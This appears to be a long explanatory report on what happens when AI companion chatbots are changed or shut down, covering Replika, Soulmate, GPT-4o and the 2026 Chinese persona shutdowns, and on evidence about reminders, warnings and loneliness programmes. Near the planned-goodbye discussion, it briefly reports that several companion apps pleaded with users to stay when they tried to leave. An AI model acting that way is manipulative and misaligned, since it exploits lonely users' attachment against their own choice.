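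The participants also hadn't chosen their companions, as Li and Chen had. Researchers gave them Jessie, Sam or an adjusted language model and paid most of them to talk to it. More than 70 per cent of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion chatbot. A character that users have chosen and shaped might make them feel more heard than Sam could, or it might be harder to stop talking to. The trials can't show which effect would be stronger.

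Many bereft users highly valued a chatbot's memory. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and half one that didn't. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it didn't affect their emotional or social health. This may be because four weeks of short chats gave the chatbot too little worth remembering.

The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI and became slightly less lonely studied people's existing use, but that use was mostly not for companionship. A better test would recruit lonely people who are about to start using a companion, make a random half of them wait six months, and ask everyone about their loneliness and their contact with other people throughout. It would need to include enough severely lonely people, the group clinicians and users disagree about most. According to the Association for Psychological Science,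 nobody yet knows whether chatbots help them. Dunn advises treating a chatbot as a snack: "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them".

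## What happens when a companion is taken away

Participants in the trials of companionship lost a chatbot they had used for a few weeks at most, so those trials can't show how it feels to lose one after two years. To study that, researchers have had to wait for companies to change or close a service, then question the users or read their posts. They have done this for two companion apps, Soulmate and Replika, and for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users regarded as a friend. Many users were distressed in the first days and weeks. Nobody followed the same people long enough to show who recovered, or whether anyone ended up better off.

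### Soulmate, Replika and GPT-4o

Soulmate's closure in 2023 resembles the Chinese shutdowns most closely, because users lost their companions altogether. The company gave about a week's notice. In the days before and after the closure, Jaime Banks (2024), a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions about the loss, their decisions and how they were coping. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Many prepared for the end together with their companions, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

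One user, Mike, told Banks about losing Anne, a character he had made. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Syracuse iSchool, Banks's department, reports that a few users were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many supported each other in online forums.

Open-ended answers are good evidence of what a loss meant to someone, but they can't show how much lonelier it made them. Users who hardly cared about the closure were also probably less likely to answer. Banks asked only about the days around the shutdown, too short a time to tell whether the recreated companions were any comfort.

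Replika's users kept their companions but found them changed. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and a companion that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting far more, but the negative share grew by about 11 percentage points and stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022,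 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, but only to about one in 150. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed it on the changes to Replika.

On 24 March, Luka gave the old version back to users who had joined before February. The researchers' data stop at the end of February, so they can't show whether restoring a companion ends the distress. The researchers also counted posts instead of following individuals, so a drop in complaints could have meant that users had recovered or that they had given up and left the forum.

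The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users, from the same research project, taken shortly after the update. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else mourned more and reported worse mental health. This is a correlation, and people who were already depressed may have been more likely to feel this way.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored the model after users objected. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

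Reactions to the first removal varied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English from just after the switch. One Japanese user had "cried all morning", while others complained only that the new model reasoned badly. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o, many of which described the model as a particular individual. One user wrote that switching to another model was "seriously like meeting a new person".

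Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, tracked the campaign for longer, through 61,846 posts from 6,270 X accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 posts gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent how the model responded, and 29 per cent users' rights. So some campaigners had lost a companion, while others were in a dispute with a company about a product they liked. Wu deliberately drew no conclusions about anyone's state of mind, and those who posted were a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's users.

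Posting was heaviest around the final retirement in February, so two weeks' notice evidently didn't prevent an outcry. Comparing February with August is little help in judging the effect of notice, because the February removal was meant to be permanent and campaigners had had six months to organise.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared, selected from 1,450 records found in four research databases. Half of the studies were purely qualitative, and none was a randomised trial. The reviewers conclude only that losing a companion "may be linked" to reactions resembling those after a break-up, or to unrecognised grief.

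### Whether users became lonelier, and for how long

Most of this research is about grief, and a person can grieve without becoming lonelier. *Disrupted Companionship* provides the best evidence on loneliness. The researchers listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion service. They analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments for 19 of these occasions, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To allow for events that affected everyone's mood, they also tracked three other Reddit communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

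The researchers used software to estimate how many posts each day showed signs of loneliness, depression and other kinds of distress. They then compared changes that broke off a relationship, by removing or sharply restricting something users needed to continue it, with changes that left it intact. They also compared companies that offered practical help, such as a way to export chats, with companies that offered none.

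| Sign of distress in posts | Rise after an average change | Extra rise if the change broke off the relationship | Extra rise if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | No clear rise | 35% | 49% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 12% | 46% | No clear difference |
| Depression | No clear rise | 10% | 8% |
| Stress | 6% | 12% | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | 10% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

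These figures are changes in odds, which are close to changes in the share of posts when a sign is uncommon. If 2 per cent of posts had sounded lonely, a 49 per cent increase in the odds would raise the share to about 3 per cent.

On average, the changes increased users' anxiety and stress but did not clearly increase their loneliness. Loneliness rose more when users lost the relationship or when the company left them to manage alone. The Chinese shutdowns count as a lost relationship because the researchers include the removal of a persona in that category, even if the rest of the platform stays open.

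The estimates are rough. The extra loneliness without practical help could plausibly be anything from 7 to 108 per cent, because companies had offered help in at most eight of the cases analysed. The plausible ranges for depression and for the average rise in suicidal thoughts include no change. The list probably also overstates the typical harm, because unless users had lost access completely, the researchers included a change only if there was a record of users objecting to it.

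Some of the distress faded quickly. The extra loneliness in communities without practical help shrank by about 4 per cent a day, and at that rate it would have disappeared in ten or eleven days. Stress after an average change would have returned to its earlier trend in about 15 days, one day after the data end. But in communities without practical help, grief-related language grew more emotionally intense throughout the two weeks of data.

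The average post on a forum can also start to sound happier without any grieving user feeling better, because devastated users may stop posting and people who never knew the lost companion may join. The software measured how people wrote, so a rise in suicidal language doesn't show how many people were in danger.

### What is known about users in China

The researchers' list ends two months before the Chinese shutdowns. No English-language study appears to have followed the Chinese users after them, so the evidence is mainly press interviews and users' posts of protest or mourning.

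The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the shutdowns in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress*, states that the removals caused "significant emotional distress" and classifies them as an incident involving actual harm. An AI system produced both the summary and the classification, and the OECD warns readers not to report them as its official view. The entry includes no measurements of its own, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence.

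Some of the people interviewed were distressed for weeks. The Shandong restaurant owner who cut her hand was still distracted a month after the shutdown. In September, Sixth Tone reported that Wang, the student from Hebei, still missed her character. Li had been rereading her chats with Scaramouche and had used text-to-speech software to save his voice. None of the four users in the article described relief. Even Chen, who had become addicted to the copy of her former boyfriend and might have gained most from losing it, wanted it back.

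Users who felt relieved would be harder for reporters to find. Many of the people in the press coverage had joined a campaign or posted a farewell, and relieved users had little reason to do either. Lumi Yu, the student who described her reaction as withdrawal, planned in July to take up hobbies, but that doesn't show what she was doing in October.

People who left a companion by choice give clearer accounts of benefit. *"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes a Reddit user whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender. They came out, began to transition and then ended the relationship because they didn't want to waste their life "hiding in a digital space". Another user quit with strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and said that not facing it alone helped most. Both users had decided they were ready to leave, whereas Li and Chen had not.

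Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that people can also react to a loss by avoiding chatbots altogether. This might give someone more time for friends, or leave her with one fewer source of company.

The Guangzhou survey of older people, which ended just before the shutdowns, recorded how lonely each person was. If its researchers can reach the same people again, they could compare those who lost a character with those who had used only the ordinary assistant and so lost nothing. No study of Soulmate, Replika or GPT-4o established how lonely users were before their loss.

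### Whether a better ending reduces the harm

Doubao's users had a gentler ending than Qwen's, with about twice as much notice and three months afterwards to read and save old conversations. Nobody has compared how the two groups fared. All four users in the Sixth Tone article had used Doubao, so it includes nobody who went through Qwen's harsher ending. Both services met the standard for notice in *Disrupted Companionship*, but only Doubao clearly met the one for practical help. Alibaba advised Qwen's users to take screenshots, which is much less help than an export tool. If the pattern on Reddit holds in China, loneliness should have risen more among Qwen's users in the first days. Researchers could check this in posts from July.

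Researchers and clinicians have suggested several ways to make an ending less painful, but have tested few of them.

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | One small experiment, with weaker support from real cases | 12 days | About 6 days |
| Saved or exported chats | Tested only together with other kinds of help | Until 15 October | Only before the cut-off |
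| An option to restore the companion | Tested only in an imagined scenario | No | No |
| A planned goodbye | Proposed only | Left to users | Left to users |
| Gradual reduction | Proposed; one company tried something similar | No | No |
| Referral to a counsellor | Proposed; not tested separately | None reported | None reported |

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of advance notice in *No Time to Say Goodbye*. They had 26 people interact with an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. People who had been warned felt less loss, and especially less sadness. The benefit was larger for those who felt a stronger bond with the companion, but with so few participants, two or three people's answers could change that comparison considerably. Participants had also met the companion only for the experiment, and a warning may help much less when someone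 has used a companion for two years.

Real cases give less reason for confidence that advance notice helps. Soulmate's users had a week's warning and still described the loss as a death. In the Reddit analysis, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Over the following two weeks, signs of depression grew about 1.4 per cent a day faster when the company had not explained the change in advance, though the plausible range again includes no effect. No study has compared six days' notice with twelve, or either with three months.

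Saving chats is the step users have most often taken on their own, and it may help or harm depending on how they use them. Li can reread hers as a bereaved person might reread letters. A Reddit user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* repeatedly loaded old conversations into new chatbots, and each time the companion went wrong and "died" again. "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain," the user wrote. The main evidence for chat exports is that loneliness rose less when companies gave practical help. But that help also included refunds, continued access to an old model, farewell conversations and mental health resources, so exports may not explain the smaller rise.

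De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 people who used AI companions to imagine an update to theirs, and tested whether being able to undo it made a difference. Those who imagined that the update made their companion cold and uninterested in them rated how much they expected to mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100, at 51 if the change was final and 39 if they could go back to the old version. The rating was 8 among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, so people expected to feel a good deal of loss even when they could have their companion back.

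Users who get a companion back can also lose it again. People who regained GPT-4o in August 2025 had it for only six more months. A company that intends to close a service permanently may do less harm by saying so clearly, because people who believe a loss is reversible tend to keep trying to undo it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* includes designs for a planned goodbye. The companion is a cartoon cloud, and users understand from the start that it won't last forever. When a user makes social progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests that it may be time to stop. The user then reviews what she has learned and joins other users in a ritual where they acknowledge that the companion mattered but wasn't real.

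The designers drew these screens for developers to discuss and did not test them on users. The screens would also suit a planned ending better than a closure forced by new rules. Telling Li that she had outgrown Scaramouche would have been untrue, and probably insulting. A simpler farewell might be enough, provided the chatbot doesn't plead with the user to stay, as several popular companion apps did when researchers tried to say an ordinary goodbye.

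Character.AI came closest to a gradual reduction. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. Some users still described the ban as "absolute hell". Nobody can say whether the limit eased the loss or only prolonged it, because there is no similar group whose access ended overnight to compare them with. A company could reduce adults' use more slowly and agree the steps with each user, as the Massachusetts psychiatrists suggest for mental health tools, but this is also untested.

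The psychiatrists' article, *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, makes the strongest case for involving a clinician, warning that ending a service may be especially risky for the rare user whose attachment has become delusional. After Replika's update, Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. China has too few counsellors to see everyone who lost a character, so a referral scheme there would have to find the small number of users at serious risk. A company could look for them during the notice period, while they were still talking to their characters.

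### What the Interim Measures require when a service ends

When a company withdraws a companion, Chinese law requires it only to give notice, with no minimum period, and to let users copy their chat records. The Measures don't require the company to arrange a farewell, reduce use gradually or refer anyone to a counsellor. ByteDance's three months of access to old chats was therefore longer than any fixed period in the rules.

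The duty to help users in crisis also becomes hard to apply once a character stops replying, because its user can no longer show extreme emotions or signal suicide in conversation with it. Yan Yongqi felt unable to go on living after losing her AI partner. A provider would have found it easiest to identify her before the shutdown, when she could still tell her companion how she felt about it.

Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring companies to file a safety assessment when they take away a humanlike service, as they already must when they launch or expand one. *Disrupted Companionship* proposes assessing such changes in advance. A company would ask whether the change breaks off relationships, whether it affects especially vulnerable users, whether users have been told enough to prepare, and what practical help they will get. ByteDance and Alibaba could have answered all four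 questions before they announced the shutdowns in July.

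## Whether limits send users back to people

Chinese regulators don't want AI companions to replace social contact, and they assume that people who rely on companions less will spend more time with each other. Sutton expected a ban to push the problem elsewhere. A lonely user who loses a companion might phone a friend, but she might also install another app or spend her evenings alone. In a trial, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks saw slightly more of other people, but few of them had used it mainly for company.

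Nobody appears to have surveyed Doubao or Qwen users about what they did after the shutdowns. The evidence comes from app statistics, which don't show why anyone joined or left, and from interviews with people who were upset enough to talk to a reporter.

### Where users went after July 2026

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, and many resented it. In *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周*, 娱乐资本论 (2026), a Chinese entertainment business outlet, describes many one-star reviews after the announcement and a rumour that ByteDance had closed Doubao's characters to drive traffic to Maoxiang. The outlet could not trace the rumour. A user called Zoe had exported her chats but didn't know what to do with them. She compared starting again in an app that charges money to raising a stranger from scratch. An existing Maoxiang user thought this unfair, since the app is free to use and any new character takes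 time to get to know.

Maoxiang's usage figures show no sign that Doubao users moved there in large numbers. Maoxiang has had between one and two million monthly users for most of its existence, with a peak of just over three million, according to 虎嗅网's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026). The number fell during 2025 and had been roughly stable for a year when the article appeared on 20 October. An influx of 1 per cent of Doubao's 345 million users would have at least doubled Maoxiang's usual audience. The totals could hide a smaller inflow, especially if existing users were leaving at the same time.

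Downloads would be a better measure of new arrivals. *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (王智远, 2026) reports that, before the shutdowns, monthly downloads on Apple devices had fallen from 2.64 million to 610,000 for Maoxiang and from 4.86 million to 930,000 for Xingye, a rival companion app made by MiniMax. A jump from such low levels in July or August would stand out, but comparable figures for those months don't seem to be public.

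Smaller companies tried to attract the displaced users. According to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, neither Doubao nor Qwen let people take a character with them, so Xingye and others advertised "one-click" moving tools and promised never to lose contact. One user who had moved from Doubao to Xingye told 娱乐资本论 that she no longer trusted big companies. Fu also reports that people uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to bring their partners back.

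Some of the alternative apps closed too. *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (象先志, 2026) lists companion services that have closed since late 2025, including Maopaoya, which had more than six million downloads. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July, the day before Doubao's cut-off. AnuNeko, a chat companion from a co-founder of the game company miHoYo, closed on 29 July, so anyone who moved there from Doubao would have lost a second companion within two weeks.

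Users can also turn to foreign chatbots, although in China they generally need special software to get around network restrictions. 虎嗅网 interviewed a student preparing for postgraduate entrance exams who had grown tired of Maoxiang's bland writing and moved to Google's Gemini. She didn't switch because of the law, but her case shows that a determined user can get beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. Character.AI is a less reliable option. It had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to 虎嗅's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), and had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

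The easiest substitute for an AI companion is an ordinary assistant. A user can paste a character's description into a new chat and ask the chatbot to play the part. App statistics don't separate this from other uses, and the totals for July are unreliable. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) puts Doubao at 529 million monthly users, almost unchanged from June, and reports that Qwen fell by 14.55 per cent to 177 million. DeepSeek, which had no part in the shutdowns, fell by slightly more. *中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명* (김, 2026) uses another data firm's estimates, which give Doubao only 338 million and show Qwen climbing to second place. Estimates that differ by nearly 200 million for one app can't show whether a few million companion users left.

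Other users apparently stopped altogether, including Tang, the fiction writer, and Wang, the student from Hebei. Neither told Sixth Tone that she was spending more time with other people. The known cases fit Sutton's prediction better than the regulators' hopes, but someone who started seeing more people after the limits would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

### Children on Maoxiang

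For minors, the move to Maoxiang may have worked against the purpose of the rules. Just Security examined the app's privacy policy dated 15 July, the day the rules took effect. The policy stated only that Maoxiang "may" require age verification. Minor mode could be triggered if a user identified herself as underage, but otherwise she or a guardian had to switch it on.

A Beijing Daily investigation found that the mode left only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. A 15-year-old looking for a friend has good reason to avoid it. China's identity system requires users to register with a phone number or an identity number, which should make the mode hard to avoid, but a child can use an adult's.

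Other companion apps were no better before the shutdowns. 虎嗅 describes some that let users skip the mode for minors with a single tap, and others that deliberately sought underage users in smaller cities. A person who makes characters for Maoxiang told 娱乐资本论 that, despite the app's lists of banned words, its algorithm promoted sexually suggestive characters more because they attracted more interaction.

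A teenager who moved from Doubao to Maoxiang went from a general chatbot to an app built around characters, with a mode for minors that she could probably leave off. Chinese media say Maoxiang has its own content review and anti-addiction system, so its practice may be stricter than its written policy. It is unclear how many minors moved.

Ruirui, a pupil about to start her final year of secondary school, had talked to an AI character for more than 200 days, according to 虎嗅. Other children had bullied her, and the character gave her comfort that she couldn't find elsewhere. Better enforcement of the limits would not give her anyone to talk to, and returning to her peers would be good for her only if they had become kinder.

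### The precedent of video games

China began trying to limit children's time on video games before it limited AI companions. In November 2019 it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

The main independent test is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023), published in Nature Human Behaviour. The researchers obtained records of more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China, covering tens of thousands of games made with Unity software. They compared rates of heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, before and after the 2019 rules.

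Heavy play didn't fall after the rules took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance that anything smaller than a doubling was too small to matter, so they didn't consider this a meaningful increase. A further analysis of the 2021 rules led to the same conclusion.

The records didn't include players' ages, which is a serious weakness in a test of rules for children. If minors had made up a fifth of heavy players and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen by a fifth, which would be easy to see in so much data unless adults had started playing more at the same time. If only a quarter of those minors had stopped, heavy play would have fallen by 5 per cent, which ordinary seasonal changes could have hidden. The study is therefore good evidence that the rules didn't have a large effect, but weaker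 evidence that they didn't have a modest one.

Industry figures are much more favourable to the 2021 limits. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. In November 2022 an industry report found that more than three-quarters of young players spent under three hours a week on games, and declared the addiction problem basically solved.

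Both results could be right. Tencent checked identities more strictly than many small developers, and children may have moved to games where nobody checked. Tencent also counts only players it recognises as minors. A boy who logs in with his grandmother's details can play as much as before without being counted, and the same method works on Maoxiang.

None of these figures measures whether children who played less saw more of their friends. The comparison with AI companions is also imperfect, because many children play online games with people they know, and a time limit can reduce that contact. Conversations with an AI companion are usually private, so limiting them can hardly reduce contact with other people, and in this respect companion limits have a better chance of helping.

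The game rules also limited only children's hours, whereas the shutdowns removed a product from everyone. A player who reaches the limit in one game can easily enjoy another, but Li built several copies of Scaramouche and was disappointed by all of them. Companion users may therefore find it harder than gamers to replace what they lost, which could lead more of them to stop using companions. It could also leave them lonelier than a child whose game is cut short.

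Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that people once feared games as addictive but later came to tolerate them, and that he expects China to regulate AI companions without banning them completely. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu she doubted the rules would substantially disrupt the business, because companies were already working on alternatives. If they are right, adults in China will keep using AI companions, and the rules' milder measures will affect more people than the shutdowns did.

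### Break reminders

Most users would never see the two-hour reminder. 虎嗅网 reports that Maoxiang's users averaged 14.8 minutes a day on the app in July. The same article describes a 30-year-old who would have seen the reminder often, because she chatted for several hours on working days and up to ten on days off. Li spread her five hours a day with Scaramouche across several sessions, so she might never have used the app for two hours at a stretch.

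Tests of similar reminders in other products have found small effects. TikTok introduced a prompt that appears to teenagers after an hour of use. In the company's own test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to court documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in 2024.

Online gambling is a closer match, because the message appears during one long session. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, studied a website that began to show a message after 1,000 consecutive games. They compared 400,000 sessions before the change with 400,000 after it. Five sessions ended at the thousandth game before the change and 45 after it, but those 45 were only about 1 per cent of the sessions that reached 1,000 games.

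Limits that people set for themselves work better. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool to cap their own time on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. It reduced their use of those apps by about 16 per cent over three months. A tool like this would suit someone like Chen, who knew that her chats with the copy of her former boyfriend had become compulsive. It wouldn't help a user who doesn't want to cut down, though the evidence suggests that a two-hour reminder wouldn't help him much either.

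### Dependence warnings

The warning that tells dependent users an AI produced the replies can work only if the provider recognises who is dependent. Hours of use are easy to count, but the Guangzhou survey suggests they are probably a poor guide to dependence. The provider could instead look for repeated failed attempts to leave, or ask users whether they still enjoy the conversations they keep returning to.

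No published experiment appears to have tested such a warning on people dependent on a companion, but research on gambling again gives some reason for hope. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth et al., 2021) combined 18 studies and found that the messages changed behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, though the results varied widely between studies.

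The wording of gambling messages may not work well for AI companions. A player can learn from a gambling message how long he has played, or that he is wrong to think a win is due. Nearly all dependent users already know that they are talking to an AI, so few would learn anything from the Chinese notice. Chen couldn't stop even though she didn't think her former boyfriend was typing the replies.

### Notices that the user is talking to a machine

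Telling users that a chatbot is not a person prevents deception, but it is less clear that it prevents attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. These users already know what a reminder would tell them. It could make matters worse for someone who is already isolated by pointing out that her only source of support isn't a person. They want researchers to find out when such reminders help and when they hurt before lawmakers make them routine.

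Their argument is plausible, but experiments support only part of it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Since feeling heard accounts for much of a companion's short-term benefit, a label could reduce that benefit.

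But the label in that experiment told people something they didn't otherwise know. Companion users have already chosen to talk to a chatbot, so a notice probably changes less for them. Participants who knew Jessie was a bot still became less lonely over 15 minutes of talking to her, so one clear notice at the start is unlikely to do much harm. The greater risk is a notice that interrupts someone in distress, such as a woman who has just written that she has nobody else to tell. A trial could test this by showing existing users the notice either at fixed intervals or only at the start of a chat, and measuring their loneliness and contact with people over several months.

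### What does reduce loneliness

Even if every limit worked, the limits would only free up users' time. Trials of programmes for lonely people suggest that free time isn't enough, because lonely people often already have opportunities to meet others.

Masi and colleagues (2011) reviewed trials of four kinds of programme in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*. Some programmes taught social skills, some offered support, some gave people more chances to meet, and some used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy to change lonely people's thoughts about others, such as the expectation that a colleague will find them dull. The programmes using cognitive behavioural methods had by far the largest effect in the randomised trials. Those that only gave people more chances to meet made almost no difference on average. *The effectiveness of psychological interventions for loneliness*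 (Hickin and colleagues, 2021) also found a worthwhile benefit from psychological treatment.

People other than therapists can help. Kahlon and colleagues (2021) tested a telephone programme in Texas during the Covid-19 pandemic with 240 adults served by a meal delivery charity. Sixteen callers aged 17 to 23, briefly trained in empathetic conversation, rang half of the adults several times a week for a month. The callers mostly listened and asked about whatever the person wanted to discuss.

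| Type of help | Evidence | Average reduction in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | Masi and colleagues, 20 randomised trials | 0.20 standard deviations |
| Changing how people think about others | Masi and colleagues, 4 of those trials | 0.60 standard deviations |
| Psychological treatments | Hickin and colleagues, 28 studies | 0.43 standard deviations |
| Friendly phone calls | Kahlon and colleagues, 240 adults | 1.1 points on a scale of 3 to 9 |

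If a programme reduces loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations, about 58 per cent of people in it end up less lonely than the average person outside it, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a reduction of 0.60, about 73 per cent do. These are useful gains, but they leave many people lonely. The largest figure comes from only four trials. Many studies compared the programme with no help at all, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving attention. Kahlon and colleagues measured loneliness only up to the end of the month.

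The telephone result is close to the 1.2-point gap between users and non-users in the Guangzhou survey, which used a scale with the same range. The telephone result is stronger evidence, however, because Kahlon and colleagues assigned the calls at random. A similar trial could compare calls from volunteers with an AI companion, which would answer the question about older people better than either study does.

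The findings on how people think about others are also relevant to Xu's avoidance loop. Someone who avoids his colleagues because he expects rejection may go on avoiding them after his chatbot disappears, unless therapy or experience changes what he expects. Song Wenxin had a different difficulty. She moved to Chengdu for her first job, knew nobody her own age there, and turned to AI for patience and advice. A mentor at work or a group for newcomers might have given her both.

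China didn't pair the Interim Measures, which impose duties on companies, with befriending schemes, groups or treatment for people who use companions less. The government's plan for a national system of psychological services runs to 2030, and the psychological support hotline that it extended nationwide in 2025 was not designed to replace a daily companion. The Measures encourage companies to provide more AI companionship for older people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that limits will send users back to people.

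A telephone programme would be cheap compared with professional care, but it would need many callers. Each caller in Texas looked after seven or eight participants, so 100,000 former companion users would need about 13,000 callers. The companies could at least have used their shutdown notices to ask users whether they wanted a call.
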